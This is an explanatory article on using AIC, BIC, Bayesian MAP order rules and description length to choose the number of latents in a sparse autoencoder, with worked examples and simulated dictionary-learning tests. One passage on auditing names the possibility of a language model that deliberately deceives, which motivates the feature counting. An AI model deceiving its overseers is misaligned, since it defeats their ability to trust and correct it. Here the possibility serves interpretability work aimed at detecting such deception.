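# Can AIC, BIC and Bayesian model selection set the number of features in a sparse autoencoder?

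## What does it mean to count the features in a network's activations?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. They have to choose the number of parts before training, and published choices range from 512 to more than 33 million. Statisticians have long had rules for choosing the number of components from data. AIC and BIC weigh a model's fit against its number of parameters, while Bayesian rules select the most probable number of components. Using any of these rules assumes that there is a number to find, and it is far from obvious that there is one for the inside of a neural network.

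### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a layer of the model produces an activation vector, a list of d numbers that one can picture as a point in d-dimensional space. Each of the d coordinates is called a neuron, and a single neuron can have several meanings, which makes the vector hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

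The usual explanation is that the network represents each feature (say, "this text is in French") as a direction in the space, not necessarily aligned with any neuron, and has more of these directions than dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed this idea, called the superposition hypothesis, using very small networks. At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular, so when there are more features than dimensions, some features overlap, and a measurement along one direction is slightly affected by others. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active on any one input.

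*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of the field, works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. The first adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1. A decoder that reads a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second is wrong only when both are present and cancel, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.01, that is one input in ten thousand. If the network used the number for only one feature, the decoder would miss the other on one input in a hundred.

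So superposition can benefit a network, and small networks trained on artificial data do learn it. For large trained networks, it remains a hypothesis. Shi and colleagues don't report any trained network for which someone has first specified a list of features, an error tolerance and a type of decoder, and then measured how many of those features a layer holds per dimension.

### The sparse autoencoder

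Classical methods such as principal component analysis return at most d directions, which is too few if the hypothesis is right. A sparse autoencoder has N units, called latents, and N is usually much larger than d. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a paper from OpenAI, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation vector x into N latent values z, and a decoder turns those values back into an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

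z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers by zero, so each latent is either off or positive. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent, and the N columns together are the dictionary. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the left-hand term is the reconstruction error and the right-hand one, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the latent values. The penalty pushes most latents to zero on any given input. It also shrinks the ones that stay on, which is one reason why Gao and colleagues prefer a variant called TopK: it keeps the k largest latents, sets the others to zero and needs no penalty. The number of latents active on an input, L0, is then simply k.

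Some latents permanently stop firing during training. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders of three widths on a middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. At every width, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. They called a latent dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens.

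| Width N | Dead latents | Latents left (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The number of latents still in use after training an oversized autoencoder is not a reliable count of features. It rises at each step in the table, with no sign of levelling off. It also depends so much on the training recipe that it mostly reflects optimisation. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no countermeasures. They then started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents on whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct. With these changes, only 7% of latents were dead in an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

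### A model in which the count has a value

For "how many features?" to have an answer, one has to say how features produce activation vectors. The simplest proposal is

x = Df + e

Here D is a matrix with d rows and N columns, one column for each feature's direction. The vector f holds the N feature values for one input, nearly all of them zero, and e is noise. Under this model, N is an unknown property of the process that generated the data, which one can try to estimate. The autoencoder's decoder estimates D, and its encoder estimates f. This is possible only because f is sparse. As Bricken and colleagues point out, recovering f from x means inverting a matrix with far more columns than rows, and infinitely many vectors f would fit if most of their entries did not have to be zero.

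When N is at most d, linear algebra can do the counting. Without noise, and with independent columns that all get used, the rank of the data matrix equals N. Past d this stops working, and three directions in a plane are enough to show it. Place them at 120° to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Suppose three features have different directions in a plane, and exactly one feature is active on each input, with a positive value. The data then lie on three rays from the origin. Their rank is 2, and adding a fourth or fifth direction in the plane would not change it, because data in a plane through the origin have rank at most 2.

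The covariance matrix does not reveal the number of features either. If the three features are active equally often and with the same range of values, the covariance is c/2 times the identity matrix, where c is the mean square of the active value. Four directions at right angles give the same matrix, and so do five directions 72° apart. Principal component analysis uses only the covariance, so it cannot distinguish three features from five, even though a plot of the points shows three rays. The evidence about N is in the shape of the cloud of points, which has that shape only because f is sparse. If all three features were active with equal values, they would sum to zero, and no decoder could distinguish that input from one with no active features.

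The choice of model also determines what counts as one feature, in this case one column. Some structure in real networks fits this definition badly. Shi and colleagues describe work on language models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, though it is disputed whether the circle is basic or a by-product of several correlated one-dimensional features. The circle could be counted as one feature, two or seven, so the number obtained by counting columns depends partly on the choice of model.

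### What goes wrong at the wrong width

We now add a little noise to the three rays, with variance s2 in each coordinate, and set every active value to 1. An autoencoder with only two latents has a large error, because it must leave out one ray or use a single latent for two of them. A fourth latent, however, lowers the error. With one column along a ray, the average squared error on that ray's points is s2, because the latent's value can absorb noise along the ray but not across it. If we replace that column with two, tilted slightly to either side, and each point uses the nearer one, the error on those points drops to (1 − 2/π)s2, about 36% of what it was. The process that produced the data still has three directions, and the fourth latent has only divided one of them in two.

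More columns would lower the error further, so reconstruction error alone will always favour the larger dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input reconstructs everything perfectly by spreading latents densely over the whole space, but has no interesting structure. They also warn that comparing errors across widths is unfair, since a wider autoencoder reaches a low error more easily.

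In real networks, the same ambiguity appears in how specific the latents are. Among the latents that Templeton and colleagues present, one from the narrowest dictionary responds to monuments and popular tourist attractions in general, while one from the widest responds mainly to the Golden Gate Bridge. The wider dictionary may have found a feature that the narrower one missed, or it may have divided a single feature into pieces, which researchers call feature splitting. Both latents make sense to a human reader, so readability can't be used to decide between these explanations. The team chose the widths on other grounds, using a scaling-law analysis to match the training of the largest autoencoder to a compute budget.

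The count has a more practical use in safety. Elhage and colleagues would like to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive, and they call the ability to "identify and enumerate over all features" a promising tool for this. Without an estimate of the total number of features, N, an auditor who finds no latent for deception in a dictionary learns only that this dictionary lacks one. According to Shi and colleagues, the team that studied Claude 3 Sonnet expected its dictionaries to contain orders of magnitude fewer features than the model. An auditor needs to know N to say how much is missing, but knowing N would not prove a dictionary complete, since one of the right size can hold the wrong directions.

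### Several counts under one name

Shi and colleagues list "How many features does a model have?" among the questions that need restating before anyone can answer them, because people use it to ask about at least four different quantities.

One count is the number of features that a layer can represent, meaning that some decoder, however elaborate, could recover their values. Classical results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, show that if at most k of N features are active at once, a layer with d dimensions is enough when d is on the order of k ln(N/k). N can therefore grow exponentially with d.

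A stricter count includes only features that are jointly readable, meaning that one fixed linear map recovers all of them to within a set tolerance on every input with at most k active. This is closer to what the next layer of a network can do in a single step. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that making N features jointly readable requires a dimension d of at least order (k²/ln k) ln(N/k), and that order k² ln N is enough. The number of features can still be exponential in d, but doubling k roughly quadruples the dimensions needed, whereas it roughly doubles them if any decoder is allowed.

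The number of features a layer can compute from others is far smaller. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied networks in which each output is the logical AND of two input features. An architecture of width d, with fixed depth and a fixed number of bits per parameter, can have at most a constant times d²/ln d such outputs if its parameters can be set to compute any assignment of feature pairs to outputs. A network specialised for one assignment may compute more.

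All three are upper bounds on what a layer of a given size could hold or compute. The first two are so high that they barely constrain an estimate of what the layer has learned in training.

The remaining quantity on the survey's list, dictionary width, is a training choice. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons. Shi and colleagues cite a similar caution from the Gemma Scope team, which released a public collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders, that many of the collection's latents probably overlap and that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

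In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) compute another number, this one from data. They take each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation across a sample and calculate F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of the entropy of those shares. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 give about 3.4. In toy models, the measure of superposition based on F correlates at 0.94 with the known structure. But F measures how evenly a network spreads its activity, so a feature that fires once in a million tokens adds almost nothing to it, even though that may be the feature an auditor is looking for. For real networks, Bereska and colleagues treat the underlying number of features as undefined and estimate only F.

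A model-order rule would estimate N in x = Df + e, the number of columns of D in the process that produced the activation vectors. This is a different quantity from the number of features the layer could hold or the width someone chose to train. The rule would compare dictionaries of several widths and stop when another latent improves the fit by no more than noise would explain, as the fourth latent did in the plane example. To turn the choice of width into an estimate of N, the rule needs a model of the noise and a dictionary whose columns the data can determine.

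## How do AIC, BIC and MAP rules choose a number of components?

An unnecessary component nearly always improves the fit a little, as the fourth latent in the plane did. To choose a number of components, we therefore need to know how much improvement noise alone would produce, and decide how much more to require. AIC, BIC and the MAP order rule set different thresholds because AIC estimates how well each model would predict new data, while the two Bayesian rules estimate how probable each model is given the observed data.

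### Why the largest model always fits best

A model with parameters θ assigns a probability density p(y | θ) to the data y. Maximum-likelihood fitting picks the parameter values θ̂ that make this density highest. All the rules below start from minus twice its logarithm, −2 ln p(y | θ̂), which we will call the misfit. If the data are n measurements with independent Gaussian noise of the same unknown variance, then

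misfit = n ln σ̂² + constant

where σ̂² is the mean squared residual. In that case, maximum likelihood is the same as least squares, and the misfit depends only on the reconstruction error. If the noise variance s2 is known, the misfit is the sum of squared residuals divided by s2, plus a constant.

Two models are nested if the smaller one is a special case of the larger. For example, a dictionary with N columns is a dictionary with N + 1 columns whose last column is never active. The larger model can reproduce any fit of the smaller one, so its misfit can't be higher. *Model Order Selection Tools* (2004) concludes that choosing among nested models by likelihood alone "fails completely", since it always returns the largest order considered. This textbook appendix builds on *Model-order selection* (Stoica and Selén, 2004), a review of these rules for engineers.

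A simple example shows how much a model can lower its misfit by fitting noise. Two models describe n measurements x₁, …, xₙ with known noise variance 1. The first fixes their mean at 0, and the second has one free parameter, the mean, which it estimates by the sample average x̄. Their misfits are Σxᵢ² and Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², so the free mean lowers the misfit by n x̄². If the true mean is 0, this improvement is the square of a standard normal variable. It is 1 on average and exceeds 2 in 15.7% of data sets, however large n is. A theorem by Samuel Wilks extends this result to most well-behaved models. For large n, q superfluous parameters lower the misfit by a chi-squared variable with q degrees of freedom, which averages q.

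### AIC and the prediction of new data

In 1974 Hirotugu Akaike proposed judging a fitted model by how well it would predict a second data set of the same size from the same source. Suppose again that the true mean is 0. On the data used for fitting, the model with a free mean has an expected misfit of n − 1, against n for the model with the mean fixed at 0. On new data, the free-mean model's expected misfit is n + 1, because x̄ differs slightly from the true mean, while the fixed-mean model's is still n. The free-mean model's misfit on the fitting data is therefore, on average, 2 lower than its misfit on new data.

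The general derivation has the same structure. Near its maximum, the log-likelihood is approximately quadratic:

ln p(y | θ) ≈ ln p(y | θ̂) − ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ J (θ − θ̂)

The matrix J, the Fisher information, measures how sharply the data determine the parameters. For large n, estimates scatter around the true values with covariance J⁻¹. Now replace θ by an estimate from an independent data set. Both estimates scatter, so their difference has covariance 2J⁻¹, and the quadratic form averages 2q for q parameters. Half of that is the expected loss of log-likelihood, and on the scale of the misfit it becomes 2q:

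AIC = misfit + 2q

The AIC rule selects the model with the lowest AIC. Up to a constant shared by all models, AIC estimates how far the fitted model is from the true distribution, measured by the expected difference in log-density.

AIC can reject a parameter that differs from zero. If the true mean in the example is μ, the model with a free mean predicts new data better only when nμ² exceeds 1. With n = 1,000 and μ = 0.02, nμ² is 0.4, so the model with the mean fixed at 0 predicts better even though the true mean is not 0. The expected improvement on the fitted data from freeing the mean is nμ² + 1, which exceeds AIC's threshold of 2 exactly when the free mean predicts better. AIC therefore makes the right decision on average, though not on every data set.

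*Principled model selection for stochastic dynamics* (Gerardos and Ronceray, 2025) tests this behaviour on a simulated particle, using two models that could not represent its true force law exactly. One model had a single parameter, and the other was a polynomial with nine parameters. AIC selected the single-parameter model for short recordings and the polynomial for long ones, switching at the recording length where the polynomial's actual error fell below that of the single-parameter model.

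The derivation of AIC assumes that n is much larger than q. For linear regression, the corrected AIC is exact and has a penalty of 2qn/(n − q − 1). With 1,000 measurements, the correction is negligible for 10 parameters, but for 500 it raises the penalty per parameter from 2 to about 4.

### BIC and the evidence

Gideon Schwarz derived BIC four years after Akaike's paper. In a Bayesian analysis, the number of components m is an unknown with a probability of its own. After seeing the data, this probability is proportional to the prior probability of m times the evidence,

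p(y | m) = ∫ p(y | θ, m) p(θ | m) dθ

The evidence is the likelihood averaged over the parameter values that the prior allows. An extra parameter raises the best likelihood but also adds many parameter values that fit badly and lower the average.

For the free mean, one can calculate the integral exactly. If the prior for μ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, then freeing the mean changes minus twice the log evidence by

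ln(n + 1) − n x̄² · n/(n + 1)

The second term is almost exactly the improvement in fit, so the penalty for the parameter is about ln n. The penalty grows with n because, after n measurements, only values of μ within about 1/√n of x̄ fit well. Those values make up a fraction of the prior of order 1/√n, and minus twice the logarithm of that fraction is about ln n.

For other models, the integral usually has no closed form. The Laplace approximation replaces the likelihood by a Gaussian bump around θ̂ with the curvature J, which gives

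ln p(y | m) ≈ ln p(y | θ̂) + ln p(θ̂) + (q/2) ln 2π − ½ ln |J|

In many models, the information about every parameter grows in proportion to n. The determinant |J| then grows as n to the power q, so ln |J| is q ln n plus terms that stay bounded. Dropping all bounded terms and multiplying by −2 leaves

BIC = misfit + q ln n

BIC's penalty is larger than AIC's once n exceeds e², about 7.4 (Gerardos, 2025, *Model selection for stochastic dynamics*).

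BIC needs no prior because the prior is among the dropped terms, but those terms are small only compared with q ln n. Nielsen, Christensen and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Model Comparison With the g-Prior*, note that the same derivation would justify a penalty of q ln(n/α) for any constant α. BIC sets α to 1, which they find unsatisfactory. In the example, a prior variance of 1/α for the mean gives a penalty of about ln(n/α), so the prior carries roughly as much information as α measurements. A very vague prior has α close to zero, which makes the penalty so large that the simplest model is chosen whatever the data are. Statisticians call this Bartlett's paradox, and it means that a Bayesian can't avoid choosing a prior by making it extremely wide.

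### The MAP order rule

The MAP order rule picks the order m with the highest posterior probability. Among all rules, it has the highest probability of selecting the correct order, averaged over the prior. Any rule selects one order for each possible data set y, and selecting m adds p(y | m) times the prior probability of m to the total probability of being correct. The MAP rule maximises this total because it selects the m with the largest product for every y. If all orders have equal prior probability, it picks the order with the highest evidence, p(y | m).

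BIC approximates this rule, but poorly when information doesn't grow in proportion to n. Petar Djurić's *Asymptotic MAP criteria for model selection* (1998) keeps the determinant |J| and evaluates how it grows for each type of parameter, so different parameters can have different penalties.

His standard case is a signal made of several sinusoids in noise, each with an unknown amplitude, phase and frequency. An error in the amplitude has the same effect on every sample, so information about the amplitude grows as n. An error δ in the frequency shifts the phase by tδ at time t. The sum of (tδ)² over n samples is about n³δ²/3, so information about the frequency grows as n³ and its penalty is ln n³, or 3 ln n. The amplitude and phase add ln n each, so the penalty for a sinusoid is 5 ln n, compared with 3 ln n under BIC with equal penalties for all three parameters. For 1,000 samples, these penalties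 are 34.5 and 20.7, while the AIC penalty is 6.

According to Nielsen and colleagues, Djurić's MAP rule and BIC are the same for sinusoids with known frequencies and for autoregressive models, which predict each sample from previous ones. They differ for polynomials and for sinusoids with unknown frequencies. *Asymptotic MAP criteria for model selection* reports that, for the models where the penalties differ, the MAP rule outperformed both AIC and the equal-penalty rule in extensive simulations.

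Information also accumulates at unequal rates across a sparse dictionary's parameters. If a column is active on one input in 10,000, only n/10,000 inputs provide information about its direction, so ln n overstates how precisely the data determine that direction.

### Two-part description length

In 1978, Jorma Rissanen derived the same formula as BIC without a prior over models, by considering how to send data in the fewest bits. The sender first transmits a model's parameters, then the data in a code that gives short codewords to values the model makes probable. The best model is the one with the shortest total message. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, stress that the probability model is only a tool for building the code, and that using it makes no claim about how the data arose.

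Given the parameters, the data take −ln p(y | θ̂) nats (a nat is 1/ln 2, about 1.44, bits). The cost of the parameters depends on how finely the sender rounds them. With steps of size δ, each parameter takes ln(1/δ) nats plus a constant. Rounding also introduces an error with a mean square of δ²/12, which lengthens the data part by ncδ²/24 nats if the information about the parameter is nc. The sum of the two costs is smallest at

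δ² = 12/(nc)

so the best step is proportional to 1/√n. Greater precision would waste bits on digits that the data don't determine. Each parameter then costs ½ ln n nats plus a constant, and the whole message takes

−ln p(y | θ̂) + (q/2) ln n

nats, which is half of BIC. Ramírez and Sapiro use the 1/√n step for the entries of a learned dictionary. They also note that the equivalence with BIC holds only for large n, and that later forms of description length use more efficient codes.

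*Model Order Selection Tools* takes the several derivations of BIC as a hint that the rule is fundamental. This support is weaker than it looks, because the Bayesian and coding arguments both assume that n measurements determine a parameter to within about 1/√n. The error in a sinusoid's frequency shrinks as n to the power −3/2, so under both arguments it is wrong to give the frequency the same penalty as other parameters.

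### One component, two verdicts

Suppose n = 1,000 and one more component adds 10 parameters and lowers the misfit by 40. AIC adds 2 × 10 = 20 for the parameters, so the total falls by 20 and the rule accepts the component. BIC adds 10 × ln 1,000 = 69, so the total rises by 29 and the rule rejects it. In bits, the component shortens the description of the data by 29 and lengthens the description of the model by 50.

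Ten superfluous parameters would lower the misfit by 10 on average, and by 40 or more in only about one data set in 59,000. Someone using a classical significance test would therefore conclude that the component captures something real. But if both models were equally probable beforehand, the odds against the component under BIC are exp(29/2), or about two million to one. These odds compare the smaller model with an average of the larger model over its possible parameter values, and an effect this weak was improbable under the larger model too.

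They are also sensitive to the constants that BIC drops. With α = 20 in Nielsen and colleagues' formula, the penalty falls from 69 to 39, and the rule accepts the component. So when BIC rejects a component near the threshold, that is not evidence that noise produced the improvement.

More data would usually show whether the component is real. Suppose 10 of the 40 units come from noise and the other 30 from a real effect of 0.03 per measurement. The expected improvement is then 10 + 0.03n, against a penalty of 10 ln n. The improvement exceeds the penalty once n passes about 2,250, and BIC will usually accept the component from then on. If all 40 units were due to chance, the expected improvement in a fresh sample would be 10 at any size, and the growing penalty would keep BIC from accepting the component.

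### Consistency and efficiency

Statisticians call a rule consistent if the probability that it selects the true model approaches 1 as n grows. BIC is consistent if the true model is among the candidates. The improvement in fit from a real component grows in proportion to n, so it eventually exceeds the penalty, which grows in proportion to ln n. The improvement from an unnecessary component stays bounded in probability while the penalty keeps rising.

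AIC is not consistent. As the data grow, its probability of missing a real component goes to zero, but its chance of accepting one superfluous parameter stays at 15.7%. A larger fixed penalty per parameter lowers that chance but doesn't bring it to zero. *Model Order Selection Tools* summarises simulations in which penalties between 2 and 6 per parameter often worked better than AIC's 2, with the best value depending on the problem, the sample size and the measure of success.

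AIC has a different advantage, called efficiency. When the process behind the data is more complicated than every candidate, no number of components is correct, so the sensible aim is to predict well. Under suitable conditions and for large n, the model AIC selects predicts about as well as the best candidate. AIC's tendency to select large models helps here because each extra component captures a little more of the process. BIC can leave out components that would already have improved the predictions, such as the one in the example above.

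BIC is the natural choice for counting features if activation vectors really follow x = Df + e, where D has a definite number of columns. If this model is only an approximation, AIC gives a good model size for predicting activations, but neither criterion estimates a number of features.

Most authors use the rules on real data anyway. *Model Order Selection Tools* acknowledges that all its derivations assume one of the candidate models is true, which is unlikely in applications. It argues that rules with sound foundations should still perform well, as maximum-likelihood estimates often do, and cites extensive simulations in support, but adds that the behaviour of the rules under wrong models "is not well understood". Good performance in such simulations usually means accurate predictions or spectra, which is a weaker standard than a correct count. Even with a correct model, consistency guarantees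 little at any particular sample size. *Model selection for sinusoids in noise*, a statistical analysis of several consistent rules, notes that their finite-sample performance depends strongly on the penalty.

### When there are very many candidates

The thresholds above are meant for comparing a few models. When someone instead searches a large collection of possible terms for the few that matter, the best of many superfluous terms can look convincing. Gerardos and Ronceray studied this problem for equations of motion with random forces. Their method searches a library of M candidate functions for the subset that describes a recorded trajectory, so there are 2^M possible models.

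If the superfluous terms behave independently, each has a 15.7% chance of passing AIC's threshold. The probability that at least one passes is 82% with 10 such terms and practically 1 with 91, the number in one of the simulated systems in Gerardos's thesis. BIC has the same problem, but less severely. At n = 1,000, its threshold is 6.9 and each superfluous term has only a 0.9% chance of passing, yet with 91 candidates the chance of at least one false acceptance is over 50%. This chance goes to zero as n grows, but slowly, since the probability for each term falls roughly as 1/√(n ln n).

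Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows how large the penalty has to be. The greatest reduction in misfit from any one of M superfluous terms grows as 2 ln M. Gerardos and Ronceray therefore set the penalty at 2 ln(M/ε) for each parameter, where ε is the tolerated probability of accepting a superfluous term. They call the criterion PASTIS and set ε to 0.001.

| Rule | Charge per parameter | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
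|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| BIC | ln n | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| MAP order rule, frequency of a sinusoid | 3 ln n | 20.7 | 41.4 |
| PASTIS, M = 100, ε = 0.001 | 2 ln(M/ε) | 23.0 | 23.0 |

PASTIS was tested on four simulated systems with known equations, including a noisy Lorenz model (a standard example of chaos) and a network of interacting species. With enough data, it recovered the right set of terms in nearly all runs. AIC and cross-validation, which scores models on held-out data, kept superfluous terms, while BIC approached the right answer much more slowly than PASTIS. The curves are averages over 48 simulations, too few to confirm an error rate of one in a thousand. PASTIS is not consistent in the strict sense, because its penalty doesn't grow with n and its error rate therefore settles near ε instead of falling to zero. A smaller ε lowers that rate, but PASTIS then needs more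 data before it accepts real terms.

The Bayesian remedy is to change the prior over models. BIC treats all candidates as equally probable, which sounds neutral but isn't. If all subsets of 100 terms are equally probable, the prior expects about 50 terms, since most subsets are of roughly that size. One can instead give every size the same probability and divide it among the subsets of that size. Minus twice the logarithm of this prior adds 2 ln C(M, q) to the criterion, where C(M, q) is the number of ways to choose q terms out of M. The extended BIC, which Chen and Chen proposed in 2008, has this form:

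extended BIC = misfit + q ln n + 2γ ln C(M, q)

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. With M = 100 and γ = 1, going from four terms to five adds an extra 5.9 to the penalty, which nearly doubles the penalty increase under BIC alone at n = 1,000.

Both corrections aim to keep out every superfluous term, which may be too strict for a dictionary with a million latents, where a few false ones would barely change the count. Stoica and Babu (2023), in *False Discovery Rate (FDR) and Familywise Error Rate (FER) Rules*, treat model selection as testing many hypotheses at once. The familywise error rate is the probability of accepting even one superfluous term. The false discovery rate is the expected share of superfluous terms among those accepted, and it seems better to control this rate when the aim is to count features.

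Dictionaries have the same problem even when only ten widths are compared, because there is also a search inside each model. On every input, the encoder selects k of N latents, and for N = 1,000 and k = 10 there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible selections. A penalty that counts only the entries of the dictionary does not account for this search.

### What the rules assume

The derivations rest on five assumptions, and the 10-parameter component from the example shows what can happen when some of them fail.

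1. The likelihood is correct, including the distribution of the noise. The misfit measures improvement in units of the noise variance. If someone assumes a known variance that is twice the real one, an improvement of 80 looks like 40, and BIC rejects a component that it should accept.

2. The samples are independent. If every one of the 1,000 measurements appears twice in the data, the improvement doubles to 80 while BIC's charge rises only from 69 to 76, so the rule now accepts the component without any new information. A superfluous component of the same size would pass AIC's threshold 44% of the time, compared with 3% for independent data.

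3. The number of parameters stays fixed as n grows. *Model Order Selection Tools* gives a counterexample from sensor arrays, where treating the unknown source signals as parameters adds new ones with every sample. Its remedy is to give the signals a probability distribution instead. The feature values f in x = Df + e raise the same difficulty, because every activation vector has its own.

4. The parameters are identifiable, meaning that different values give different distributions of the data, and J has an inverse. A superfluous column that is never active violates this, since it can point in any direction without changing the fit. Models of this kind are called singular and need a different penalty.

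5. The fitting procedure reaches the maximum likelihood. The training of a sparse autoencoder doesn't guarantee this, as the effect of the recipe on dead latents suggests. If training finds a worse solution at the larger width, the misfit can rise where a true maximum could only fall, and the criterion will select the smaller dictionary because of the optimiser.

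## Can these rules find the size of a sparse dictionary when the true size is known?

AIC and BIC require a parameter count, which isn't obvious for a sparse dictionary. A dictionary with N latents has about Nd decoder entries, but each input also has its own selection of k latents and values for them. With enough inputs, these selections and values outnumber the decoder entries. Whether a criterion finds the true N can depend on how we count them, even on simulated data that follow x = Df + e exactly.

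### Three ways to count complexity

Suppose the noise e is Gaussian with the same unknown variance in every coordinate. The n activation vectors contain nd numbers, so the misfit becomes

misfit = n d ln s2(N) + constant

Here s2(N) is the mean squared residual per coordinate for the best dictionary with N latents. The size of the penalty depends on what we count.

We can count only the decoder's parameters. Each column has d entries, and fixing its length at 1 removes one degree of freedom, which leaves N(d − 1) parameters, or about Nd. We can also count the nk values of the active latents, although their number grows with n. A third option is to count the decoder entries and add the information needed to identify the active latents, which is ln C(N, k) nats per input, or roughly k ln N when k is small. This added term is doubled to put it on the same scale as the misfit.

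Dumitrescu and Giurcăneanu (2019), in *Adaptive-Size Dictionary Learning Using Information Theoretic Criteria*, include all of these terms. In our notation, their extended BIC is equivalent to

n d ln s2(N) + [N(d − 1) + nk] ln(nd) + 2n ln C(N, k)

The logarithm is ln(nd) because they treat every coordinate of every vector as a measurement. The table gives the size of each term in one of their test settings, with n = 4,000, d = 64, k = 4 and N = 128.

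| Term | Penalty | Total at N = 128 | Extra for a 129th latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder entries | N(d − 1) ln(nd) | 100,420 | 785 |
| Values of active latents | nk ln(nd) | 199,250 | 0 |
| Naming the active latents | 2n ln C(N, k) | 129,460 | 252 |

At a fixed k, the latent values add the same amount to the criterion's penalty at every width, so they don't affect the choice of N. They matter when choosing k or comparing autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, whose L0 can change with the width.

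The penalty for naming each point's active latent protects the criterion against feature splitting. In the example with three rays in a plane, replacing one column with two tilted ones cut the error on that ray's points to 36% of s2. If s2 is known, this lowers the misfit by 0.64 for each of those points, or by 0.21n overall. For n = 1,000 the misfit falls by 212, while a decoder-only penalty adds just ln 1,000 = 6.9 for the angle of the new column, so a criterion with only that penalty would select four latents instead of the true three. Naming one latent out of four instead of one out of three adds another 2n ln(4/3), or 575, which outweighs the drop in misfit, so the full criterion selects three.

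A decoder-only penalty does suit a different misfit, based on the probability density of x averaged over all possible feature values. Three noisy rays already describe that density correctly, so a fourth column can improve the fit only by matching chance variation. But a sparse autoencoder provides a reconstruction error, which is already lower because the encoder chooses latents to suit each input.

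### The penalty for a rare latent

BIC's ln n is too large for a rare latent, since only the inputs on which it fires provide information about its direction. Suppose a latent is active on a fraction p of the inputs, with mean squared value a² when active. Each of those np inputs adds a²/s2 to the information about each decoder entry. Djurić's MAP rule keeps the logarithm of the information, so the penalty for the column is

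d ln(np a²/s2) = d ln(np) + d ln(a²/s2)

The last term doesn't grow with n. Dropping it, as BIC would, leaves d ln(np) in place of d ln n.

*Rebuilding Factorized Information Criterion* (Hayashi, Maeda and Fujimaki, 2015) derived a general form of this penalty for models with hidden variables. For a linear basis with Gaussian noise, the penalty is d times the log determinant of ZᵀZ/s2, where Z is the n × N matrix of latent values. If the latents rarely fire together, ZᵀZ is nearly diagonal, and the penalty is close to the sum of the separate terms above. A dead latent makes the determinant zero, and the remedy is to remove the latent and evaluate the smaller model. The paper's numerical study used Bayesian principal component analysis, whose components are active on every input, so it did not test the penalty on a sparse dictionary.

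Similar corrections exist for other models. *Choosing the number of factors in factor analysis with incomplete data* (2022) penalises each variable's parameters according to how many observations that variable has. *Robust M-Estimation Based Bayesian Cluster Enumeration for Real Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2020) bases each cluster's penalty on the data points in that cluster.

The difference is large for rare latents. With n = 10⁹ and p = 10⁻⁶, a latent fires on 1,000 inputs. The penalty for its direction is d ln 1,000 = 6.9d under the corrected rule and 20.7d under ordinary BIC. If the latent accounts for a squared error equal to 1% of the noise energy, d·s2, on each of those inputs, it lowers the misfit by 10d. The corrected rule therefore accepts it, and ordinary BIC rejects it.

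The other terms can still reverse this decision. An efficient code for recording when the latent fires takes about ln(1/p) + 1 nats per firing. For 1,000 firings, this adds 29,600 to the penalty on the scale of the misfit, or 7.2d if d = 4,096. The total penalty is now 14.1d, and the criterion rejects the latent. But the constant that we dropped is not small here. The entries of a unit-length column are typically about 1/√d in size, and a prior that reflects this changes the penalty for the direction to d ln(np a²/(d s2)), which is 2.3d. The total falls to 9.5d, and the criterion narrowly accepts the latent again. So for latents this rare, the decision depends on the prior and the code as well as on the data.

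### Tests of the criteria

Dumitrescu and Giurcăneanu tested their criterion on simulated signals in 64 dimensions. They drew 128, 192 or 256 atoms in random directions, made each of 4,000 signals from a random combination of k atoms, and added Gaussian noise. The signal's energy ranged from 10 times the noise's (10 dB) to 10,000 times (40 dB).

Their algorithm adjusts the size of a single dictionary during training. It alternates between selecting k atoms for each signal and improving the atoms with a fast version of K-SVD, a standard dictionary-learning method. Every five rounds, it ranks the atoms by the energy they contribute and computes the criterion for the full dictionary and for versions without the weakest 1 to 19 atoms. It removes five atoms if a much smaller version has the lowest value, removes one if a slightly smaller version does, and adds five random atoms if the full dictionary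 does.

The true dictionary had 128 atoms. The algorithm started from random sizes between 80 and 180 and was given the correct k, which ranged from 4 to 12. The average final size over 50 runs was between 127.9 and 129.2 in all 20 combinations of k and noise level, and individual runs ended between 124 and 143. In a typical run, the dictionary grew beyond the true size while the error reached its minimum, then shrank with almost no change in the error, so it was the penalty that brought the size down to the true one.

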